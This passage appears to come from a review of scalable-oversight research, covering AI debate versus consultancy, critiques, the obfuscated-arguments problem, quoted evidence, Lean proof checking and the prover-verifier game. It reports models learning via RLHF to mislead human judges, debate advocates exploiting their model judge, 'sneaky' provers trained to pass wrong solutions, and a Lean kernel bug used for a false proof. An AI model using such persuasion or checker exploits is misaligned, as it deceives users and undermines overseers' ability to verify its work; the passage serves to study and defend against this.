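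Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy across the tasks. When a text was hidden from them, all but the weakest judge were also more accurate with debate than when answering alone, though judges who could read the text did better still. On the text questions with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. The weakest judge did better by answering directly, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself.

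This pattern fits Guo and colleagues' proof that an explanation can help only by saving work when it is based solely on what a person can already see. Following an argument and its rebuttal may take as much skill as solving the problem. A quotation from a text the person cannot see adds information and takes little skill to read.

Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is probably easy to beat, because a consultant assigned the wrong answer half the time is an unusually bad adviser. In ordinary use, a model chooses which answer to defend. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is still in the position of a judge in a consultancy. The outcome then depends on how often the model is right. Bowman and colleagues' participants questioned a single model that had not been told to mislead them, and scored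 about ten points higher than the model alone.

Kenton and colleagues looked separately at debates and consultancies in which the advocate defended the answer it would have chosen. Judges found a consultant about equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. In debates, where an opponent argued back, judges were much more likely to reject a wrong answer but somewhat less likely to accept a right one.

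To illustrate this trade-off, suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 84 right. A judge who hears only the model accepts 90% of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. This judge makes 77 correct decisions, and false trust (the share of accepted answers that are wrong) is 16%. A judge who also hears an opponent accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. This judge makes 75 correct decisions, but false trust falls to 11%. The opponent is worth having if accepting a wrong answer is sufficiently worse than rejecting a right one.

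### Judges who already have an opinion

Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they want to hear, in which case an advocate could win by agreeing with the judge. This worry applies more to questions about vaccines, on which many readers have an opinion, than to questions about an obscure science-fiction story, on which few do.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. They recruited 68 judges from 650 candidates: 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. GPT-4o played the advocates and could cite reference material. The judges decided whether each claim was true before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy.

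In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) controlled starting beliefs more directly. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and wrote a true and a false general statement about each, along with ten pairs of more specific ones. For example, someone who believes that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will probably also be wrong about American policy towards them in the 1970s. In each condition, about half the participants started with the true general belief and half with the false one. Claude Opus 4.5 played the advocates, and 507 people took part across five conditions. The table shows how accurate judges were before and after hearing the arguments in both studies.

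| Judges | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| COVID-19 claims, sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Scientific developments | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

On the COVID-19 claims, debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. Consultancy lowered the accuracy of people with mainstream views and raised that of sceptics. The two groups started with nearly the same accuracy, so knowing which group someone belonged to did little to predict whether they were right about a particular claim.

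In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges who heard from a lone consultant ended up agreeing with it in 84% of the sessions in which it was right and 63% of those in which it was wrong. Judges with mainstream views were especially easy to mislead. When they began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 39.5% kept it.

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, judges' accuracy rose 16 points after debate. The gain was statistically significant, but it overstates what they learned, because the debate group happened to start well below 50%. If its members had guessed again at random, they would have averaged 50%, a gain of almost nine points. Their final accuracy was only nine points above the consultancy group's, and with about 80 or 90 people in each group, a difference that size could easily be due to chance.

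Another of the five groups read a debate and then discussed it with other people. Its accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate and stayed about the same after the discussion. The gain after the debate was not significant after correction for the number of tests, but the group had started near 50%, so guessing again cannot explain the rise. Together, the two groups' results make it likely that debate helps people somewhat on these questions, though many still choose the wrong answer.

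Language models were less consistent as judges. When Carro and colleagues gave them no starting beliefs, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, which could be chance, and from 72.3% to 47.5% for the small model Gemma 3 4B. Results were also mixed when the researchers instructed some models to hold true or false general beliefs. They suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and many of the facts were probably in these models' training data. A language model's response to a debate can therefore be a misleading guide to how people would respond.

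### Critiques

A critique points out a flaw in an answer without defending a different one. Suppose a model writes a program that calculates averages, and the critique is that the program will crash on an empty list because it divides by the number of items. A reader can check this by running the program on an empty list. A sound critique can let a reader confirm in moments a flaw that might have taken hours to find.

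Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to criticise summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some in summaries that other people had written to mislead. The researchers also found signs that models may be able to detect flaws that they do not mention in their critiques.

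In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) did the same for computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, human raters preferred the model's critiques to those written by people in 63% of cases. The model also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones.

Imaginary flaws matter most when the reader cannot check them. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 programs have a bug. A critic finds the bug in 70 of these, but also reports an imaginary bug in 90 of the 900 sound programs. A reader who can check the reports dismisses the imaginary ones and accepts 930 programs, of which 30 are faulty. False trust, the share of accepted programs that are faulty, falls from 10% to 3.2%. A reader who cannot check the reports has to reject every program the critic complains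 about, which lowers false trust to 3.6% but also rejects 90 good programs.

The critiques protect neither reader from the 30 bugs that the critic missed. A reader who knows how often a critic misses bugs can allow for unreported ones, but cannot learn that rate from the critiques. For critiques to help, the critic must also have information that the reader lacks. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, which found that debate helped only when the advocates were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

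Sometimes the reader cannot tell whether the flaw a critique points out is real. Irving and colleagues propose having another system criticise the critique, then another criticise that criticism, until the reader can judge the last statement. This process is called debate when each side has an advocate.

### When the more persuasive side is wrong

In a debate, each advocate tries to convince the judge, and a convincing argument can be wrong. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised the question of whether people could judge accurately if the advocates were much better than people at persuasion and deception. Irving and colleagues admit that training AI systems to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous, but they reply that a deceptive advocate faces an equally capable opponent with a strong incentive to expose the deception.

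Khan and colleagues tested this by making their advocates more or less persuasive. They had a model write up to 32 drafts of each argument and used only the most convincing one. More persuasive advocates made a language-model judge more accurate in a debate, but less accurate when it heard from a single consultant. The extra drafts helped advocates for right answers more than advocates for wrong ones, and the stronger advocates also used more genuine quotations. One would expect this if the evidence in a text mostly favours the right answer and better advocates are better at finding it.

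The finding may not extend far beyond tasks with a hidden text. Kenton and colleagues saw only a slight improvement with stronger advocates across their tasks, and strong and weak advocates differed little on text questions with nothing hidden. The models in both studies had also received training that encourages honesty, which may make them worse at defending wrong answers. GPT-4 lied clumsily in Michael and colleagues' consultancies, which fits this explanation. Michael and colleagues add that even their skilled human debaters may have missed the best strategies for a dishonest advocate.

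Training can make this weakness worse, because a model trained to win debates will learn whatever persuades the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that such training made judges more accurate. In a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, as described by Carro and colleagues, training raised accuracy on mathematical problems, but the advocates also learned to exploit the language model that judged them.

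Judges can make fewer errors by declining to decide when they are unsure. In Khan and colleagues' study, people were at least 75% confident after debates on about two-thirds of the questions, and they were right 94% of the time in those cases. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, judgments that met the same threshold were right only 74% of the time. Choosing a threshold therefore requires results on similar questions, which may not exist for tasks that nobody can grade.

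### Flaws that neither side can find

An opponent has to find the flaw in a bad argument before refuting it. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. The advocate who says the proof is wrong has to name the first faulty step. The two advocates then argue about that step until they reach an inference small enough for the judge to check, even without understanding all the terms.

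Now suppose Alice knows the conclusion is false because she has found an exception, but the exception is too complicated for the judge to follow. Bob's proof has a thousand steps, one of them is wrong, and neither advocate knows which. If Alice challenges a step at random, she has one chance in a thousand of finding the error. Beth Barnes described this difficulty in a 2020 post on the AI Alignment Forum and called it the obfuscated arguments problem.

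The judge has no good rule for cases where Alice cannot locate a flaw in Bob's argument. If Bob wins these cases, he can win with a false claim by making his argument long enough. If Alice wins by insisting that there must be a flaw somewhere, she can defeat any long proof, including a valid one. The judge could safely declare the question undecided, but that would give up on the hard problems people most need help with.

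Irving and colleagues' mathematical result avoids the problem by assuming perfect advocates, who would find the faulty step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) uses advocates with limited computing power and shows how a bounded number of human judgements could be enough to supervise very complex computations. That helps an honest advocate who can carry out the computation and see where the other side's version goes wrong, but not Alice, who has no correct proof to compare with Bob's.

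In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose that one advocate, Bob, should break a claim into smaller ones and the other, Alice, should estimate how likely each is to be true. Alice would no longer have to find the flaw in Bob's argument to doubt its conclusion. If she rated each of his thousand steps 99.9% likely to be right, and errors were independent, the probability that every step was right would be only 0.999^1000, or about 37%. But the method works only for arguments whose conclusions do not depend on tiny changes in these estimates, which rules out long chains in which every step is essential.

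The experiments with stories cannot show how often the problem would arise. An advocate who has read a 5,000-word story can usually find the line that refutes a false claim about it, and the judge can read that line. The problem is more likely in long proofs, large programs and scientific arguments that draw on hundreds of papers, where an advocate may have good reason to doubt a conclusion without being able to point to the mistake.

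## Quoted evidence, sources and formal proofs

Some explanations let a person check an answer without an opponent to search for flaws. They point to something outside the model, such as a sentence in a published source, that the person can compare with the answer. The person does not have to trust the model, as with a highlighted route through a maze. The strongest explanations of this kind are formal proofs, which a computer program can check line by line.

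### Checking a quotation

A quotation can fail as evidence because it is made up, its source is unreliable, it does not support the answer, or it leaves out something that would change its meaning.

Confirming that a quotation exists is the easiest check, because a program can search the source for the exact words, as the software did in the debates about hidden stories. Paraphrases are harder to check. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT argue from Wikipedia passages for the false claim that Joe Torre's 2,326 wins rank third among baseball managers. Torre ranks fifth, but ChatGPT wrote that he ranks third according to the evidence.

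A genuine quotation can come from a bad source. The AI Incident Database, a collection of reports about AI failures, describes a test in which researchers asked ChatGPT, then running the older model GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. It referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. A user who compared such an answer with the text of the paper would find that they matched, and would learn of the problem only from the retraction notice.

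Real evidence may also fail to support the answer. Si and colleagues had ChatGPT argue against the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune. ChatGPT cited real proposals for future missions and concluded that more than one spacecraft had been there, but the proposals don't show that a second spacecraft had visited Neptune.

Omissions usually take the most work to find. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) uses the claim that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating the energy that went into building it. The claim comes from a meme that misrepresents a quotation. The original author wrote that a badly placed windmill may never generate that much energy, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less. The missing words could have been anywhere in the original, or the correction could have been in a different source. When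 one sentence settles the question, as with Einstein's birthplace, much less can be left out.

### Passages compared with a model's account of them

Si and colleagues tested whether people judge claims more accurately with source passages or with a model's explanation. They recruited 80 crowd workers in five groups of 16, and each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers, and checking each one required at least two Wikipedia sentences. ChatGPT, using the older GPT-3.5 model, read ten retrieved passages about each claim and judged 78% of the claims correctly.

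| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. Checking a claim took them 1.0 minute with the explanation and 2.5 minutes with the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. Some wrote that the explanation looked convincing because it quoted the passages, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

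Even with the passages, people missed a lot. Ten passages contained about 1,880 words, which take seven and a half minutes to read at an ordinary speed. People spent a third of that time, so they must have searched for relevant lines, helped by highlighted keywords. The passages also lacked some of the evidence needed for 18.5% of the claims. ChatGPT was less accurate on those claims too (67.6% compared with 80.4%), because it had read the same incomplete passages. Comparing its explanation with the passages would not have revealed the missing evidence.

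People who saw both the passages and the explanation accepted 57% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts, compared with 65% for people who saw only the explanation. The difference was not significant, and each group made only about 70 judgements of wrong verdicts. The group that saw both had an overall accuracy of about 77%, calculated by weighting the two columns by how often ChatGPT was right. No group was more accurate than it would have been by accepting every ChatGPT verdict.

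When people who saw only the explanation rejected a wrong verdict, their most common reason (41%) was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected the true claim that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then explained that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in a Bronx cemetery. A reader could catch this error without opening a source, but not if the false explanation were consistent with the verdict.

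Newer models can still be convincing when wrong. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had several frontier models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could substantially raise or lower people's belief, and arguing for the truth was not consistently more persuasive. The researchers told the models which side to take and allowed them to lie, so the result does not show how often models mislead people in ordinary use.

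### Links that few people open

Many chatbots now add links to their answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI system, which was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, three links, or both. The links led to real, relevant pages that tended to be accurate.

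| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without help, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links alone made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as a checkable explanation should. The effect was modest, and even with links people did little better than chance.

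Participants could have done much better by reading the linked pages, but 189 of the 308 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open any. People chose for themselves whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful or more doubtful. Even those who clicked accepted 63% of the wrong answers. The decisive fact may be hard to find even when it is on the linked page.

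Kim and colleagues also found that three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, while none of the explanations for right answers did. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is just under half. People still accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was contradictory, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The researchers did not add or remove contradictions, so some of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

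### Evidence on the same screen

Warren and colleagues let people see the evidence without leaving the page. Their 208 participants each judged eight claims from fact-checking websites. A language model had labelled each claim true or false and was wrong on half of them. Two boxes beside the verdict opened to show the documents the model had used. Participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

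64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened one. Participants accepted 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, so false trust (the share of accepted answers that are wrong) was about 33%. Accepting every verdict would have made it 50%.

One group saw only the verdict and a certainty score. A second group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 57% and 55% in the groups with explanations. The share of wrong verdicts that people used did not differ significantly between the three groups. It was 35.5% without an explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of the certainty. The explanations apparently saved some reading without much harm, but with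 about 70 people in each group, the study could have missed an increase of several percentage points in the use of wrong verdicts.

Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people judge the model's output successfully whichever explanation they saw. The good results fit this conclusion, but every group had the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much they helped. A comparison with Kim and colleagues' study cannot show this either, because that study used questions chosen for their misleading answers. Still, the difference between the studies in how many people read the sources is too large to dismiss. Sun (2026) suggests three possible reasons for it in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that includes the experiment: opening a box took less effort than following a link, the explanations referred to particular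 parts of the documents, and fact-checking may have seemed more important than answering trivia.

The first people to test the design had no time limit and had to decide whether each claim was true. They often read the documents and ignored the model, so the researchers added a time limit and changed the question to get people to consider the model's verdict. Ignoring the model was sensible, since the two short documents gave the testers all they needed to do the task themselves. Someone with hundreds of documents could not do the task alone and would need the model to pick out the right ones.

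Sun warns that an explanation built from cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive, and that people may be less able to notice the cherry-picking in longer or more complex documents. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat all the documents as reasonably reliable, so their experiment left out a check that real sources require. Some participants looked for other signs of quality and trusted documents more if they contained statistics, even though anyone can invent statistics.

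### What a proof checker does

A formal proof removes most of these doubts, because a program checks every step. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes how mathematicians can now use AI to check their papers in Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms (statements taken as true without proof) and results already proved. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, makes this decision. *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026) adds that people can export a proof and check it independently.

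This small example proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem sum_even (a b : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨j, hj⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨j + k, by omega⟩
```

The first line defines an even number as twice some whole number *k*. The next two lines state the theorem, and the last three prove it. The proof takes a number *j* with *a* = 2*j* and a number *k* with *b* = 2*k*, and gives *j* + *k* as the number whose double is *a* + *b*. The word "omega" calls a procedure that does the arithmetic. If the proof gave *j* − *k* instead, Lean would reject it.

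If "2 *" is deleted from the definition, a number is "even" if it equals some whole number, which is true of every number. Lean accepts the same proof, but the theorem is now trivial. Lean cannot check whether the definition matches what the author meant by "even", so a person has to read it.

The statement of the theorem also needs a reader. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is 3 or more. The faulty version is

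∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

In Lean, ℕ means the whole numbers including zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false and has no valid proof. This kind of mistake is fairly safe because it prevents the proof from passing. A mistake that makes a statement too easy, like the missing 2, is less safe because it lets the proof through.

People must also check a proof's assumptions. An author can declare any statement an axiom, and someone who declares that 1 = 2 can prove anything. An author can also write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Lean can list everything a theorem depends on, and proofs in ordinary mathematics normally need only three standard axioms. Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, includes a project whose list contains only those three and no "sorry".

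The proof checker can itself have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about sequences of whole numbers, that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. The developers fixed the bug one hour after it was reported, according to their account quoted in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A separate checker called nanoda did not have this bug, according to the release notes from Lean (2026), but it had a different one. Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both. Using two checkers makes this kind of failure less likely but does not rule it out.

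### Results that no person had found

A reader can accept a formal proof without understanding how anyone could have found it. The mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that for *n* points on a flat surface, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than *n*. In 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample, and the GitHub user plby published a formal Lean proof of it in *Erdos90*. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten other new results by an internal model, which then wrote a Lean proof of each. Finding the solutions would have cost about $2,000 in total at OpenAI's ordinary prices.

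The project listed by Reservoir proves a deliberately weaker result about the same conjecture. OpenAI's construction produces at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs for some fixed δ > 0, while the weaker result does not include this guarantee. Both disprove a form of Erdős's conjecture, so a reader told only that "the proof is checked in Lean" cannot tell which result Lean checked.

This problem affects part of the much larger collection that OpenAI posted on 6 October 2026, which contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had posted the code alongside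 these papers without claiming that it proved their main theorems.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code, according to Xena. Lean catches this kind of mistake, since the faulty step would not follow from the one before. But the withdrawals are weak evidence that the papers with code are more reliable. They all came from a single error, and more than half of all the manuscripts had no code, so a randomly chosen one would probably have had none either.

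Xena recommends that readers compare the Lean statement with the paper and then run the code themselves. Running the code can be hard. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory. He could check the proof only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how Anthropic's model Claude produced the proof in about eleven days, using only the three standard axioms.

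People need to read just the one line that states the theorem, which uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. Anyone who knows what those mean can check that line, and the program can check the other 13 million lines.

Other theorems are much harder to state. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, including exceptional cases called sporadic groups. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof, but about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked that the sporadic groups are defined correctly. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against a faulty definition that leaves a real group off the list, because the classification would then be false and a sound checker would accept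 no proof of it. But it isn't evidence against errors that make the theorem too easy, such as a definition of "simple group" that excludes some of the groups the list is supposed to cover.

Expert-checked libraries of definitions reduce the work. Lean's main library, Mathlib, is one, but it lacks many of the definitions that recent theorems need. AI can now write new definitions much faster than people can read them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into formal language, but warn that doing it poorly would probably cause lasting damage.

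Formal proofs can also cover software. A proof might show, for example, that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The user does not have to read the code or trust the model that wrote the proof. But the proof does not cover larger inputs, and a program without memory errors can still give wrong results. Someone has to decide whether the proved property is the one users need.

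### Why a diagnosis has no such proof

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises. In mathematics, the premises are definitions and axioms, so people can settle them by agreement. A diagnosis depends on facts about one patient and on general claims about disease, and either can be wrong even when a program has verified the logic.

The model in Chanda and colleagues' study diagnoses melanoma when it finds at least two known signs of the disease in a skin image. A program could prove that this rule gives "melanoma" whenever two signs are present. It could not prove that the signs are there, because nobody has defined a grey pattern exactly in terms of pixels, and clinicians often name different signs on the same image. It also could not prove that a lesion with two signs is cancer, since some harmless moles have them too. A biopsy can usually settle whether the lesion is cancer,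 but it does so with new evidence from the patient that an explanation of the image cannot provide.

Medicine can still use formal proofs for narrower claims. For example, a program could prove that dosing software never recommends more than a set maximum. The proof would protect patients from one kind of mistake, but it wouldn't show that a dose below the maximum is right for a particular patient.

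The evidence in deception detection is also outside the text. A hotel review is fake if its writer never stayed at the hotel, and nothing in the wording can prove that they did. A booking record could come close to proving it. The record would work like a quoted source, and someone would have to obtain it, check that it was genuine and confirm that the guest wrote the review.

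## Training models to give checkable explanations

People can check a quotation or a formal proof against something outside the model, but the value of ordinary written reasoning depends more on how developers trained the model.

### What human approval rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the first model to score well with it. If the model is right in a share *a* of cases, and people accept a share *p* of its right answers and a share *q* of its wrong ones, then

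approval = *ap* + (1 − *a*)*q*

Suppose the model is right 60% of the time, and people accept 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. People then approve 70% of its answers. Raising accuracy to 70% would raise approval to 75%, but getting people to accept 60% of the wrong answers, with no change in accuracy, would raise it to 78%. If people cannot tell right answers from wrong ones at all, they accept both at the same rate, and improving accuracy does not raise approval.

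*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in two small models that are now old. One answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The 35 people who judged the arguments could read the story and had three minutes per question. The ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers and how often their verdicts were wrong overall.

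| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted: before | After | Mistaken verdicts: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, predicted verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' own accuracy barely changed. With the first reward, people made more mistakes than they would have by tossing a coin.

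The reward for programs imitated how the students checked them. In a pilot study, the students wrote only two or three simple tests per program. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the student's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer structure made the error easy to find. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540), so they were not making less effort.

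Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose, and people's acceptance of wrong answers increased much less. But the models' arguments about the stories were generally unconvincing and left people unsure, so this training did not produce useful explanations either.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the original study's code. The training program cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models did not see the stories. When Chandna and colleagues reran one of the story experiments with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests with people.

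They attribute the original effect in this experiment entirely to the missing text, but their results don't quite support that. When they cut the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or its step-by-step reasoning must therefore have made a difference too.

Wen and colleagues reply to the critique in the version posted on the forum LessWrong. They write that popular training software commonly cuts long texts, and that they deliberately withheld the stories from the reward model because real raters do not have time to check long articles.

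The critique gives good reason not to treat the percentages in the table as typical of RLHF. But the flawed set-up resembles the case where a checker cannot do the task. The model usually could not work out the answer and the reward model could not check it, so training could reward little except persuasion. Chandna and colleagues accept that this incentive to persuade exists, and write that it has already led deployed systems trained on user feedback to mislead people.

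### More accurate models

Zhu and colleagues measured balanced verifiability, their score for how well explanations help raters judge answers, at successive stages of training for two small open models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2. Developers trained these models first to predict text, then on example answers, and then on pairs of answers in which one was preferred. Three language models served as raters. The table shows the results for Tulu on school arithmetic. Its last four columns give the share of correct verdicts after raters saw the explanation, grouped by how they had judged the answer without it.

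| Training so far | Accuracy | Balanced verifiability | Wrong, first accepted | Wrong, first rejected | Right, first rejected | Right, first accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | 32.4% | 0.737 | 0.703 | 0.897 | 0.633 | 0.716 |
| Example answers | 65.9% | 0.854 | 0.717 | 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.955 |
| Preferences | 82.2% | 0.823 | 0.602 | 0.824 | 0.889 | 0.977 |
| Final model | 88.2% | 0.839 | 0.656 | 0.830 | 0.897 | 0.974 |

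Verifiability rose by 0.05 to 0.13 from the start to the end of training for both models on all four sets of questions, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as stagnant. Most of the gain came from the explanations becoming much better at confirming right answers.

Preference training seems to have made errors harder to see. At this stage, Tulu's score on school arithmetic fell from 0.717 to 0.602 for wrong answers that raters had first accepted. Both models' scores fell on all four sets of questions for wrong answers that raters had first rejected. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes all explanations more fluent, which removes signs of error.

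Raters may also miss more errors because a better model gets the easier problems right. Its remaining mistakes are on harder problems, where errors would be more difficult to spot even if the writing had not changed.

The size of the fall is also uncertain. On school arithmetic, the final Tulu model scores 0.656 on the first group of wrong answers in this comparison, 0.506 when Zhu and colleagues compare it with other models, and 0.424 in their rewriting experiments. That spread is larger than the fall from 0.717 to 0.602. The fall appears in both models and on all the question sets, and that consistency is better evidence than any one of these figures.

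Zhu and colleagues also compared seven finished models and found that the more accurate ones tended to have less verifiable explanations. Qwen3, for example, was right on 98.0% of competition maths problems, but its balanced verifiability was 0.516, about what it would be if raters had accepted everything. Qwen3 gave so few wrong answers to the 200 questions that a handful of mistakes in the answer key could distort this score. Llama 4 Maverick was a clear exception to the trend, as it was right on 90.3% of the same problems and had the highest verifiability of the seven, at 0.833.

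These results are weak evidence about the effect of model size. Zhu and colleagues group Qwen3 with the large frontier models, but the version they tested has eight billion parameters, about as many as the small models in the comparison.

### The prover-verifier game

If training for approval rewards persuasion, developers could instead train a checker to catch misleading explanations and reward explanations that pass it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tested this at OpenAI on school arithmetic problems with known answers (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, 2024).

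In the game, a helpful prover tries to convince a verifier with correct solutions, and a sneaky prover tries to convince it with wrong ones. One language model plays both provers, with a different instruction for each. The verifier is a much smaller model that scores how likely a solution is to be correct. In the main experiment, its original training used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's.

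In each round, the researchers first train the verifier to score right solutions higher than wrong solutions to the same problem. Then they train the provers against that verifier by reinforcement learning. They add the provers' new solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round, so that it includes the sneaky prover's most convincing wrong solutions as examples to reject. Both models start the next round from their original state.

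The provers' reward depends on how far a solution's score is above or below the average for its batch. If it is above average, the prover gains the difference when the answer suits its role and loses the same amount when it does not. Any solution at or below the average earns −1. In an invented example, the verifier gives four solutions scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, which average 0.5:

| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
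|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

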